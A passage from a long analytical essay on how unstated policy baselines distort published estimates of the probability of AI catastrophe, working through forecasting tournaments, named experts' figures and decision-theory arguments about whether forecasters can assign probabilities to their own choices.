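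The condition does make the change during the evening easier to interpret. After the event, the mean rose to 56.9% and the median moved to the 60% to 80% range. Both questionnaires included the instruction to assume no significant outside intervention, so a new opinion about what governments will do should not have caused the rise. People may have come to see the technology as more dangerous, or to trust companies less to restrain themselves, since the condition did not rule out voluntary restraint. Some may also have felt social pressure to agree with the speaker. With the 2023 wording, a loss of faith in governments could also have caused the rise.

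### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-term questions, discussed their forecasts in teams and wrote down their reasons. The main question on AI extinction was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or to reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and it mentioned no policy. Grace and colleagues report that the median for 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

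The written reasons show that some participants had included society's response in their estimates. Forecasters with low estimates argued that regulation would develop if AI became a threat, that humans would keep control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that people who understood the danger would prevent many of the imagined disasters. One suggested that the countries where most leading AI researchers want to live could pass laws steering those researchers toward safer work. Another argument was that forecasters tend to underestimate defensive measures when they have no past cases to guide them.

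Forecasters with higher estimates expected a weaker response. Some thought people would dismiss the danger because it sounded strange, or neglect it because accidents and illness seemed more pressing. Others pointed out that companies and countries can profit by taking risks with everyone's safety. They also argued that companies and governments might have no time to prepare if simply making a model larger suddenly produced human-level AI.

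Even with one precisely worded question, two forecasters could give different answers only because they expect different policies, as Ben and Carla did in the treaty example. If both put the risk at 10% without effective regulation and at zero with it, the one who thought effective regulation 90% likely would answer 1%, and the one who thought it 50% likely would answer 5%. That fivefold difference is nearly as large as the eightfold gap between the two medians.

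The participants disagreed mainly over whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way of killing almost everyone. Many superforecasters saw the recent progress as another round of hype. Others doubted that any AI would bother to hunt down people in remote places. Regulation was one of several further points of dispute. No one measured how much each dispute contributed to the gap, so there is no basis for concluding that politics explained most of it.

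A questionnaire after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Among those who responded, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for experts. The comparison is imperfect, because the earlier estimates counted only extinction caused by AI and the later ones did not specify a cause. There was no matching pair of questions that assumed strong or weak regulation, so the tournament does not show how much either group's estimate depended on the policy response it expected.

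Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. This gave participants a reason to guess what others would assume about policy, but no way to find out whether those assumptions were right.

Checks of short-term accuracy help little in judging estimates of existential risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy*, superforecasters and experts did equally well overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, and both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Faster progress than expected is a reason to raise an expected-response estimate made in 2022, but stronger concern among governments and companies would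 be a reason to lower it.

### Later work by the Forecasting Research Institute

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together people concerned about AI risk and skeptics to find out why they disagreed. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups started about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century, and neither moved much toward the other. They looked for questions with answers in the near future that might bring them closer, but one of the best they found would be expected to close the gap by only about one point.

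The groups were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including major population declines and very low well-being. The skeptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. This suggests that much of their dispute was about timing and about extinction in particular, rather than about whether AI is dangerous at all. The longer period also makes a policy baseline much harder to define, because nobody can describe what "business as usual" would mean for AI policy over a thousand years, though its meaning is fairly clear for the next five.

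In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts who repeatedly answer questions about AI. In an early survey, the experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most closely resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first presented as the probability of that scenario. The two are different, because an expert could predict a 23% share while being sure that most of the panel would not choose the rapid scenario. After readers objected, the institute changed the report to match the question, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

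A policy condition is just as easy to omit. If someone reports that a Harvard audience put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at about 50% but leaves out the sentence in parentheses, an estimate that assumes no outside intervention looks like an overall forecast.

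## When two estimates can be compared

A reader who doesn't know which baselines two figures assume may see a disagreement that doesn't exist. If two people share Forecaster A's beliefs, but one reports the business-as-usual estimate of 40% and the other the expected-response estimate of 23%, they will seem to disagree about AI. The reader may also miss a real disagreement, like the one between Ann and Dev, whose totals matched in the treaty example. Forecaster B gives the three policy paths the same probabilities as A, but thinks the risk is almost the same on all of them.

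| Path | Probability of the path | Risk according to A | Risk according to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.3 | 40% | 26% |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 20% | 22% |
| Strong | 0.2 | 5% | 21% |
| All paths | 1.0 | 23% | 23% |

B might believe that the outcome depends mostly on whether AI systems happen to learn acceptable goals, and that extra safety work would rarely change this. A campaign that moved 0.1 of probability from the weak path to the strong one would cut the risk by 3.5 percentage points according to A, but by only 0.5 according to B.

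Unstated baselines can reverse a comparison. If A reports 23% assuming the expected response and B reports 26% assuming business as usual, B seems slightly more worried than A. But if both assume business as usual, A's estimate is 40% and B's is still 26%, so A is much more worried.

Two estimates can sometimes be compared even though their baselines differ. Suppose forecaster A reports 40% for business as usual and forecaster B reports 50% for the expected response. If both think the response to AI risk can only reduce the danger below its business-as-usual level, B's business-as-usual estimate must be at least 50% and A's expected-response estimate at most 40%. B is therefore more worried on either baseline. This reasoning fails if either forecaster thinks governments and companies may cut back their present efforts, because the expected response could then be worse than business as usual.

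### Averaging unlike figures

Published collections of estimates often mix baselines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. To show that experts take the danger seriously, it cites Yoshua Bengio's 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" and Dario Amodei's 10–25% chance of a disaster on the scale of human civilization. It also cites the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming that someone develops AI able to outperform humans at every task.

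Bengio's figure probably assumes business as usual. According to ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023), he combined a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade with a more than 50% chance that AI or its users would turn it against humanity on a large scale. He thought there was "maybe" a 50% chance of holding off such attacks. If the chance of an attack is 80%, these figures give 20% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2).

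Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives a formula with very similar steps:

Risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

A is the event that, within ten years, people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B is that someone deliberately gives such an AI a catastrophic goal, and C is that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. The square brackets contain the probability that at least one of B and C happens. D is that existing defenses protect us anyway. Bengio assumes "no structural and relevant regulatory change" for all four probabilities and describes the result as the risk in a status-quo scenario. He may have made the same assumption in the interview, but ABC News does not report that he did.

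If he did, his unconditional estimate could be well below 20%. Bengio writes that restricting access to such AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. Suppose the 80% chance of an attack comes from many people who are each equally likely to cause one, independently of the others. With a thousandth as many people, the chance of an attack falls to about 0.16% and the overall risk to 0.04%. If Bengio thought such a restriction had a 50% chance of happening, his unconditional estimate would be about 10%. But he may have expected much less from policy, since ABC News reports that he thinks the existential risk would remain even with heavier regulation.

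Amodei stated no baseline. The survey question let respondents assume any policy except one that permanently prevents such AI. The survey's 38% is a share of respondents, not a probability of catastrophe.

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and refer readers to collections of expert opinion rather than averaging the three statements. They argue that a 10% chance is unacceptable. A government considering their treaty would need to know the risk without it, which is higher than 10% if the experts already allowed for some chance of a treaty. The mixed baselines may therefore make the case for the treaty look weaker than the experts' beliefs justify.

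Averaging such a list can produce a number that nobody believes. Suppose ten people all hold A's beliefs, and five report A's business-as-usual estimate of 40% while five report A's expected-response estimate of 23%. The mean is 31.5%, which matches neither estimate. If eight of the ten report business as usual the following year, the mean rises to 36.6%, although nobody has changed their mind. The median can be even more misleading, because it is 23% if four of the ten report business as usual and 40% if six do.

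Asking everyone for separate figures helps, but an analyst should calculate each person's total before averaging. Ann and Dev both gave a total of 20%. On average, they put the chance of a treaty at 57.5%, and the risk at 5% with a treaty and 47.5% without one. Combining these averages gives about 23% instead of 20%, because Dev thinks a world without a treaty is both more dangerous and less likely than Ann does.

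Estimates in these lists can differ in hidden ways besides their policy assumptions. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Geoffrey Hinton as putting the risk at more than 50%, while Axios gives his estimate as 10–20%. The higher figure is his own impression, and the lower one is what he believes after taking other people's opinions into account. An average that includes Hinton depends on which figure the compiler happened to find.

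### Changes over time

A forecaster's estimate may fall because society has reduced the danger, or because the danger turns out to be smaller than the forecaster had feared. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord calls these causal and evidential changes in risk, and illustrates them with climate change. Efforts to limit warming have kept emissions below business as usual, which is a causal change. As scientists learned more, the UN's climate panel also narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would produce, from 1.5°C to 4.5°C down to 2.5°C to 4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely. This change is evidential, because the climate was never as sensitive as people had feared.

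Either kind of change could lower Forecaster A's estimate by about the same amount. If governments become more active, A might change the probabilities of the weak, moderate and strong paths to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, which would lower the expected-response estimate from 23% to 16%. If researchers instead discover that AI is easier to control than they had thought, A might lower the estimated risk on every path by 30%, which would also bring the expected-response estimate down to about 16%.

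The difference matters if people respond to the lower figure by relaxing. A return to the weak path would put the risk at 40% if only governments had changed, but at 28% if AI had proved easier to control. A could show which had happened by also publishing a business-as-usual estimate, as long as "business as usual" kept referring to the same level of effort. That estimate would stay at 40% after a purely causal change and fall to 28% after the evidential one.

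Ord described the changes in AI risk since he wrote *The Precipice* as mixed, and did not revise his estimate of 1 in 10. He thought a race between the largest technology companies had made matters worse, while new government attention to AI safety had improved them. Both changes are causal. The shift from game-playing systems to language models is harder to classify. Language models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, so Ord thinks the remaining challenge is to make them care about those values. The shift is partly a discovery about which methods work and partly a result of what companies chose to build.

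Better governance was not automatically a reason for Ord to lower his estimate, because the 1 in 10 already allowed for a substantial response. A forecaster who expects a response should change their estimate only to the extent that they were uncertain about it. Suppose that A learns which path the world is on, and that this reveals nothing new about the danger. A's estimate rises from 23% to 40% on the weak path, and falls to 20% on the moderate path or 5% on the strong one. A therefore thinks there is a 70% chance that the estimate will fall. That is no reason to lower it in advance, because the rise of 17 points on the weak path is large enough to balance the possible falls:

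0.3 × 17 − 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 18 = 0

A forecaster who was more confident than A of a strong response would revise their estimate less when it came. If they gave the strong path a probability of 0.9 and the weak path 0.1, and assigned each path the same risk as A did, their estimate would be 8.5%. That estimate would fall by 3.5 points, to 5%, when the strong response arrived. B's estimate would fall by 2 points on the same news, from 23% to 21%, because B never thought the response would help much.

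People who don't know the baseline can easily count a response twice. A thinks the risk on the strong path is one-eighth of the risk on the weak path. If governments take the strong path, a journalist might divide A's published 23% by eight and report that the risk is now about 3%. The correct figure is 5%, because the 23% already included some chance of a strong response.

An apparent change of mind may also come from comparing a conditional statement with an unconditional one. In 2023, Paul Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. In September 2026, as he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that he expected humanity to lose control permanently of any superintelligence built "without more robust alignment", according to Axios. The two statements don't show whether he has become more worried, although the second sounds much more pessimistic. If "expect" means a 90% chance, the second is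 consistent with his old 22%, provided that he thinks there is about a 24% chance of someone building superintelligence that way.

### How large a gap a baseline can explain

Published estimates run from almost 0% to almost 100%, so differences in baseline may seem too small to matter. Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview series *Doom Debates*, asks his guests for their p(doom) because he thinks their policy views follow largely from it. His best example is a debate in November 2025 between the physicist Max Tegmark, who wanted a ban on superintelligence, and Dean Ball, who had helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan and opposed the ban. Tegmark put his p(doom) at over 90%, and Ball put his at about 0.01%, which Shapira rounded up to 0.1% in his summary.

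Both men assumed no new regulation, so a difference in baseline cannot explain this gap. Shapira asked Ball for the probability of doom if society let AI develop without "layering on additional regulation". He then asked Tegmark for his p(doom) without repeating the condition, but Tegmark supplied a similar one himself and later stressed that his 90% applied only "if we do no regulation". Tegmark called himself "quite optimistic" because he thought China would not allow a race to build a technology it could not control. If, for example, he gave regulation an 80% chance of removing the danger entirely, his unconditional estimate could be as low as 18%.

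Ball and Tegmark defined doom slightly differently. Ball meant AI systems taking over the world and killing large numbers of people, while Tegmark meant humans losing control. Even if only a tenth of such losses of control led to mass deaths, Tegmark's figure would be over 9% on Ball's definition, or 900 times as high as Ball's.

They also expected different things of companies. Ball thought that if a model seemed likely to overthrow the US government, the leading AI companies would alert the government instead of releasing it. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it if they had known what it would do. If new regulation is ruled out, this part of their dispute is about whether companies would notice the danger in time and hold back.

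In the evidence so far, changing the baseline has shifted estimates by much less than the gap between Tegmark and Ball. Ord's Russian roulette comparison implies a factor of two for the total risk. Christiano gave 22% with realistic efforts and at first 50% with none. In the Delphi study, the business-as-usual figure for competitive dynamics was 2.4 times the figure with mitigations. For environmental harm, it was only 1.4 times as high (17% against 12%), according to the trade publication PPC Land.

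One person's figures can differ by more than this. Greenblatt's risk estimates for his five plans range from 7% to 75%. A table by Charbel Raphael on the AI Alignment Forum also lists how likely each plan is, from 5% for the plan with strong international cooperation to 45% for the one that relies on a small team inside a company. Weighted by these probabilities, the average risk is about 38%, which is about half the risk of the worst plan and more than five times the risk of the best.

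If a business-as-usual estimate and an expected-response estimate rest on the same beliefs, those beliefs limit how far apart the two can be. The expected-response estimate must be at least the business-as-usual risk multiplied by the probability of business as usual, because the other paths cannot contribute less than zero. If the business-as-usual estimate is ten times the expected-response estimate, a person who holds both must give business as usual a probability of no more than 10%.

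| Business-as-usual estimate | Expected-response estimate | Highest possible probability of business as usual |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.01% | about 1 in 9,000 |

These are the highest possible probabilities because they assume that every other path eliminates the danger. If the other paths only halve the danger, the two estimates can differ by at most a factor of two. A best-response estimate has no such limit, since a forecaster can always imagine a safer path.

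Different policy baselines could easily explain the differences between the best-known figures, such as Hinton's 10–20%, Bengio's 20% and Amodei's 25%. Bengio may have been no more worried than Ord, even though his 20% is twice Ord's 10% for unaligned AI. Ord's estimate accounts for the expected response, and his business-as-usual figure could be anywhere from 10% to about 27%. Their estimates also cover different periods and outcomes, and Bengio counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic.

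Shapira has conceded that arguing over 30% and 70% would be a waste of time if everyone's estimate lay between 10% and 90%. He defends asking the question because more than a third of his guests either give a figure outside that range or dispute the use of probabilities. On this view, the answer provides perhaps one bit of information, which is whether someone takes the danger seriously at all. The answer usually still provides that information when people don't state which policies they assume, except when their estimates are near 10% or 90%. For example, someone who gives 15% for business as usual and 8% for the policy response they expect would be above or below 10% depending on which figure they reported.

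Shapira also predicts that if Tegmark and Ball both moved to an estimate of, say, 25% or 40%, they would start proposing very similar policies. Forecasters A and B show why this might not happen. Their business-as-usual estimates are 40% and 26%, but A thinks the strong path would cut the risk by 35 points and B thinks by only 5. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would create some risk of authoritarian rule. If the strong path required such a treaty, and the treaty added a 10-point risk of authoritarian rule that both forecasters considered as bad as an AI catastrophe, A should still support the treaty and B should oppose it.

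## Whether forecasters should count their own actions

Anyone who estimates the expected response to AI risk has to predict what people will do, and the forecaster is one of those people. Some critics think this makes p(doom) the wrong thing to estimate, because it treats choices people are still free to make as fixed. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calls the concept "badly misleading". He thinks humanity could make choices that lead almost inevitably to doom within decades, or choices that make doom extremely unlikely. He became frustrated with the term after repeatedly hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, ignoring that their own choices could change the outcome.

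Another critic asks readers for the probability that they will say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next 60 seconds. An observer might sensibly estimate it, but readers would do better to ask whether they want to say it. On this view, a single unconditional figure obscures people's power over the future. Readers can take it to mean that things will turn out fine, that they won't, or that chance will decide, and there seems to be little reason to act in any of these cases.

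The obvious reply is that people can assign a probability to something they influence. One reader, alone at a computer with no reason to speak, put their own chance of saying "Zimbabwe" at close to zero. Someone who disagreed with Nielsen pointed out that people ask whether their country will win a war, or whether a new virus will overwhelm its hospitals, although both depend heavily on what people do. Nielsen's own examples support this reply. He recalls that many of the disasters he feared when he was young never came, sometimes because people dealt with the problem, as governments did with the ozone hole through the Montreal Protocol. A forecaster in the early 1980s who expected such a treaty could reasonably have counted it when estimating the danger to the ozone layer.

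A forecaster can also give a high estimate without being fatalistic. Another commenter gave a 7% chance that any human will be alive in 100 years, but a 98% chance if all AI research magically stopped. On these figures, a halt would cut the risk of extinction from 93% to 2%, so this forecaster believes that human choices make a large difference.

The critic with the "Zimbabwe" example accepted that people can have probabilities for outcomes they control, but still objected that someone who makes a forecast without thinking about their own power may forget that they have it. Nielsen's evidence for this psychological claim is what he has heard people say. The effect could also go the other way, since Gowers avoided the subject of AI risk because he feared that a high probability would oblige him to act.

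### The argument that deliberation crowds out prediction

Some philosophers defend a stronger claim, that people deciding what to do cannot rationally assign probabilities to the options they might choose. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this in 1977, and Isaac Levi later gave the view its usual name, "deliberation crowds out prediction". If they are right, a forecaster with some influence over AI may have no probabilities for their own choices to use in calculating p(doom).

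Suppose that Erin, a famous scientist who shares Forecaster A's beliefs, is deciding whether to warn governments about AI or stay silent. If she gives the warning, the weak, moderate and strong paths have A's probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the risk of catastrophe is 23%. If she stays silent, the probabilities shift to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the risk is 0.5 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% = 28.5%. Her choice reveals nothing new about the danger. The argument then has five steps:

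1. Having a credence commits a person to a betting rate. If Erin's credence in something is 60%, she regards $60 as a fair price for a bet that pays $100, and would either buy or sell the bet at that price.
2. Erin can make sure of winning any bet that she will give the warning, simply by giving it.
3. Her willingness to buy such a bet therefore depends on how much money she would gain, and not on the ratio of the price to the payout.
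4. So she has no betting rate for the warning, and therefore no credence that she will give it.
5. Her unconditional probability of catastrophe is P(warning) × 23% + P(silence) × 28.5%. Without a credence in the warning, she cannot calculate it.

The first four steps follow Spohn's argument as Rabinowicz reconstructs it in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, and the fifth applies it to p(doom). The third step is the least obvious. Suppose Erin would prefer to stay silent, but would give the warning for any gain above $50. Someone offers her a bet that costs $60 and pays $100 if she gives the warning. She would gain only $40 by winning, so she refuses the bet and stays silent. If the bet instead costs $900 and pays $1,000, she would gain $100, so she buys it and gives the warning. Someone with an ordinary credence who would pay 90 cents for each dollar of payout would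 also pay 60 cents. Erin pays 90 cents but refuses to pay 60, so neither decision corresponds to a credence.

Rabinowicz distinguishes this strong thesis from a weak one, which says only that people cannot give probabilities of zero or one to the options they are choosing between. The weak thesis creates no difficulty for p(doom). Erin could still give, for example, a probability of 80% to her issuing the warning, and her total would be 24.1%.

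### Replies to the betting argument

In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), the philosopher James Joyce rejects the link between credences and bets, arguing that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Erin's case shows why bets on one's own acts are a poor measure. The $900 bet gave her a reason to issue a warning that she would not otherwise have issued, so we can infer very little from her buying the bet about how likely she thought the warning was before the offer. A small bet on tomorrow's weather doesn't change the weather, so it can reveal what the bettor already believed.

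Rabinowicz accepts the link for the sake of argument, though he notes that a person might have a probability that never shows up in bets. He also points out that Spohn tacitly assumes the person is certain of acting rationally. Suppose Erin thinks she has a 30% chance of losing her nerve at the microphone. The $900 bet now has an expected payout of $700, so the ratio of price to payout matters again. A defender of the thesis could answer that she is now betting on her nerve, which she can't control, and that the thesis covers only what she can do at will. That answer protects the thesis but makes it less relevant to p(doom), because whether a person will campaign against AI risk for ten years depends on much more than a decision made today.

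Spohn thought that almost anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things they can bring about as they please. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) says he does not find it absurd. He argues that people deciding what to do are uncertain what they will do, and that probability is the best theory of uncertainty we have. A diner still choosing a wine can judge that she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and that either is more likely than a shot of petrol. It is hard to see how she could make these comparisons if she had no degree of confidence in any of the options.

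The thesis also implies that credences disappear and return without new evidence. In Hájek's example, a person gives a 50% chance to ordering red wine this evening, starts to deliberate at seven o'clock, and then makes a decision. The thesis allows a credence before seven and after the decision, but not during the deliberation. This gap conflicts with standard Bayesian theory, which says that people should change their credences only in response to evidence. In another of his cases, someone studies the options and habits of an unidentified person, works out what that person will probably do, and then learns that they are that person. It would be strange if learning this eliminated the prediction.

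Hájek's last objection matters most for p(doom). If people may not have a credence about an act they are still deciding on, they also may not have one about anything they believe to be connected with it. Suppose that Erin, while still deciding whether to give the warning, says that the probability of catastrophe is 25%. Because she puts the risk at 23% with the warning and 28.5% without it, her total implies a 64% chance that she will give it. If she may not have that credence, she may not have the total either. The same would be true of anyone whose choice could affect the danger. Hájek concedes that defenders of the thesis can accept such consequences, but that is a lot to accept because of an argument about bets.

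In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, his reply to Rabinowicz, Levi maintained that the case for the thesis was sound and that it mattered for theories of rational choice. Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of the disagreement is about terminology or about which model of belief people use. This seems right, at least for the betting argument. If a credence is a betting rate, Spohn's conclusion follows fairly easily, but if it is any degree of confidence in a claim, as in most discussions of p(doom), the argument fails at its first step.

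The thesis looks stronger, but is still too broad, as a claim about what evidence people should use when deciding. Vavova describes it as the view that it is irrational, while deliberating, to consider evidence about what one is likely to do. Erin could misuse such evidence by reasoning that she will probably stay silent and so need not prepare a speech. But if she knows that she tends to lose her nerve, she could use that evidence well by recording the warning in advance. Ignoring this tendency would make her less likely to do what she thinks is best.

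Even if the strong thesis is correct, it removes less from p(doom) than it first appears to. Rabinowicz reports that Levi allowed people to have probabilities for choices they will face later, and most of a forecaster's choices about AI over the next decade are of that kind. A person may also be able to predict their own behavior when forecasting and set the prediction aside when choosing. Once Erin has decided, she has a view about what she will do. *Prediction and Decision*, a 2026 paper, describes such a view as resting on reasons for acting instead of evidence of likelihood. She can include that view in her estimate, with some allowance for failing to carry out the decision.

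### States that do not depend on acts

Leonard Savage's decision theory, published in 1954, does not require people to assign probabilities to their own acts. An act determines an outcome in each possible state of the world, and only the states have probabilities. The value of an act is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the states. But the person must describe the states so that their probabilities do not depend on the act. Richard Jeffrey's theory drops this requirement by using the probability of each state given the act. As Rabinowicz explains, Jeffrey treats acts as propositions like any other, and the original version of his theory implied that people assign probabilities to their own acts. Rabinowicz thinks a more cautious version could avoid this. In that version, Erin could assign a probability to catastrophe given her silence without assigning one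 to her silence.

Savage requires that the states of the world not depend on what people do. A familiar fatalist argument violates this requirement. According to this argument, campaigning is a waste of effort if AI will destroy humanity and unnecessary if it will not, so nobody should bother. The argument treats "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" as independent of what people do, but the purpose of a campaign is to change which of them occurs.

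Erin can avoid the mistake by choosing states that describe how governments and companies would react to each of her options. The table gives one set of such states that fits her path probabilities.

| Path the world would take | Probability | Risk if Erin gives the warning | Risk if Erin stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak either way | 0.3 | 40% | 40% |
| Moderate with the warning, weak without | 0.2 | 20% | 40% |
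| Moderate either way | 0.3 | 20% | 20% |
| Strong with the warning, moderate without | 0.1 | 5% | 20% |
| Strong either way | 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Weighted average | | 23% | 28.5% |

The warning makes no difference in 70% of these cases, but it still lowers the average risk by 5.5 percentage points. Erin can calculate this without predicting what she will do.

### The range over one's own acts

A forecaster who accepts the strong thesis can report a range of estimates, one for each act they might choose. Erin's range runs from 23% to 28.5%. Any probability she gave to the warning would put her total within that range, so she can still give an estimate, though the thesis rules out a single figure.

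Other people can still give a single figure. The thesis concerns only the person who is deciding, so a colleague who thinks Erin has an 80% chance of giving the warning can report 24.1%. The colleague's figure may be more useful than Erin's range to a reader who wants to know how dangerous the future is. Erin needs the two ends of the range to make her decision, and a single figure of her own would not help.

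Matters are more complicated if Erin also has views about what a catastrophe would reveal about her behavior, because Rabinowicz shows that conditional probabilities in both directions can determine the missing credence. Suppose she thinks there is about a 76% chance that she gave the warning if a catastrophe happens, and about an 81% chance if none does. Together with her 23% and 28.5%, these figures imply that she has an 80% chance of giving the warning. A consistent defender of the thesis would have to say that she can't hold all four conditional probabilities.

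For most people, the range is far too narrow to matter. Suppose a voter has a one in ten million chance of moving the world from the weak path to the strong one. The paths differ in risk by 35 points, so the voter's range is 0.0000035 points wide. One participant in the online debate thought their own best and worst future choices probably differed in risk by less than 0.01 points, which is still too small to show up in an estimate that most people would round to the nearest percent.

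A person can sensibly leave their own choices out of a forecast because they barely affect it, and still take those choices very seriously. The voter's choice changes the probability too little to affect the estimate, but it would save about 280 lives in expectation if the catastrophe were human extinction, and that can be a good reason to act.

The width of the range depends on which acts a person includes. Erin might do more harm by campaigning for faster AI development than by staying silent, but if she would never do that, including it would exaggerate her influence. The width also depends on the person's position. Someone who could choose the world's policy path would have a range from 5% to 40%, which are A's best-response and business-as-usual estimates. No single person has that much power, but the heads of large AI companies may have far more than Erin. Nielsen's complaint applies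 most strongly to them, because a chief executive who quotes a single p(doom) may be leaving out a choice of their own that could change it by several points.

### People who decide alike

One person objected to exchanging p(doom) figures, arguing that a probability should not depend on one's own actions. By their account, the reply was to ask whether they really thought they could change the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of percent. The objector conceded that this was a good answer and could only suggest that their decisions might be correlated with those of many other people.

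The suggestion is that people who reason in similar ways will tend to reach the same decision, so each of them should consider what happens if all of them act. Suppose that 10,000 AI researchers are deciding whether to join a campaign, and that each one who joins lowers the risk by 0.0005 points. If all of them join, the risk falls by 5 points. How much of this reduction one researcher should consider depends on how much more likely each of the others is to join, given that this one does:

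change in risk = 0.0005 × (1 + *r* × 9,999)

Here *r* is the increase in each other researcher's probability of joining.

| Increase in each other researcher's probability (*r*) | Reduction in risk if one researcher joins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 points |
| 0.01 | about 0.05 points |
| 0.1 | about 0.5 points |
| 1 | 5 points |

Even a weak correlation therefore matters in a large group. With an *r* of 0.01, the researcher's decision is associated with a reduction 100 times as large as they could achieve alone. A researcher who also accepts the strong thesis about deliberation must lack credences about the whole group's choices as well as their own, like the person in Hájek's example who expects their twin to make the same choice. With perfect correlation, an ordinary researcher would then have a range almost as wide as Erin's.

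Critics in the same online discussion doubted that such correlations are common. One argued that the correlations probably weaken very quickly, perhaps exponentially, as two ways of making decisions become less alike. Others replied that people's decisions are more alike than those of randomly chosen computer programs, because people share an evolutionary history and a culture and copy ideas from one another.

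However, a shared background does not establish that *r* is large. A researcher who knows that colleagues read the same papers and share the same worries can use this to predict what they will do, and the researcher's own decision may then add very little to the prediction. A high *r* requires something closer to Hájek's twin, whose decision the person expects to match their own whichever way they decide. Campaigners differ in their jobs, families and tolerance for conflict, so few of them can expect 10,000 others to match their decisions in this way.

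Decision theorists also disagree about whether the correlation should count at all. A causal decision theorist would count only the 0.0005 points by which the researcher's own choice changes the risk, plus the effect of anyone they persuade, and would treat the rest as evidence about what other people will do. An evidential decision theorist would count the full amount. People often cite voting as a reason to count the correlation, since a single vote hardly ever decides an election but a large group of like-minded voters often does. But someone may vote without relying on any correlation, simply because they think a tiny chance of deciding an important election is worth an hour of their time.

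One person's decision to act can also make others less likely to act. If a donor pays for a safety project, other donors may decide that it no longer needs their money. In the example of the 10,000 researchers, if each new member leads one other person to leave the campaign, joining has no effect on the risk. The size of a group also matters little if its members have almost no influence even together. One commenter expected this to become more common as AI companies use their most capable systems internally, where the public sees less of them and fewer people can affect what happens.

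None of this changes what an expected-response estimate should be. An outside forecaster already has to predict how many of the 10,000 researchers will join, allowing for the possibility that the same events may sway them all. The correlation affects only how much of that total one researcher should treat as depending on their own choice.

The argument is most convincing for groups such as the staff of a single AI company, who have similar training, hear the same internal news and could change the company's behavior if enough of them objected. But they can also talk to each other. If a letter takes effect only when 400 employees have signed it, each can sign knowing they will not act alone, whatever they believe about correlated decisions.

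## Whether an estimate should count the response it is meant to provoke

Publishing an estimate of AI risk can itself affect the risk. Most people's estimates make no measurable difference, but a warning from a famous scientist or an official panel may lead governments to act, and the danger may then be smaller than the warning suggested. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes this puzzle, in which a high estimate can make a disaster less likely and a low one more likely.

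Suppose Farah chairs a panel whose reports governments read closely. She thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is 40% if nobody responds to her next report, and that announcing a probability *p* will cut this risk by the fraction 1.5*p*. Announcing 20%, for instance, would cut it by 30%, to 28%. For simplicity, assume that the response reveals nothing new about the danger, and that nobody would respond to the danger without the report, so 40% is also her business-as-usual estimate.

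| Announced figure | Cut in the risk | Risk after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 40% |
| 10% | 15% | 34% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 40% | 60% | 16% |
| 60% | 90% | 4% |

### Belief, announcement and decision

Farah's private credence is the probability she actually gives to a catastrophe, which may differ from the figure she announces in the report. Her credence depends on what she plans to announce. If she is sure she will announce 40%, her credence should be 16%, because she expects the announcement to provoke a response that lowers the risk.

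A minister deciding whether to act needs estimates of the risk with and without action. If the proposed response would cut the risk from 40% to 16%, the minister should compare those two figures, whatever Farah expects the minister to choose.

Doctors face a similar problem. British guidelines recommend considering statins, which lower cholesterol, for anyone whose estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 10%. A doctor deciding whether to start treatment needs to know the risk without it, as *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* points out. But some patients in the data behind such an estimate will have started treatment later. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, warn that the estimate may therefore include some of the benefit of treatment, although people use it as the risk without treatment.

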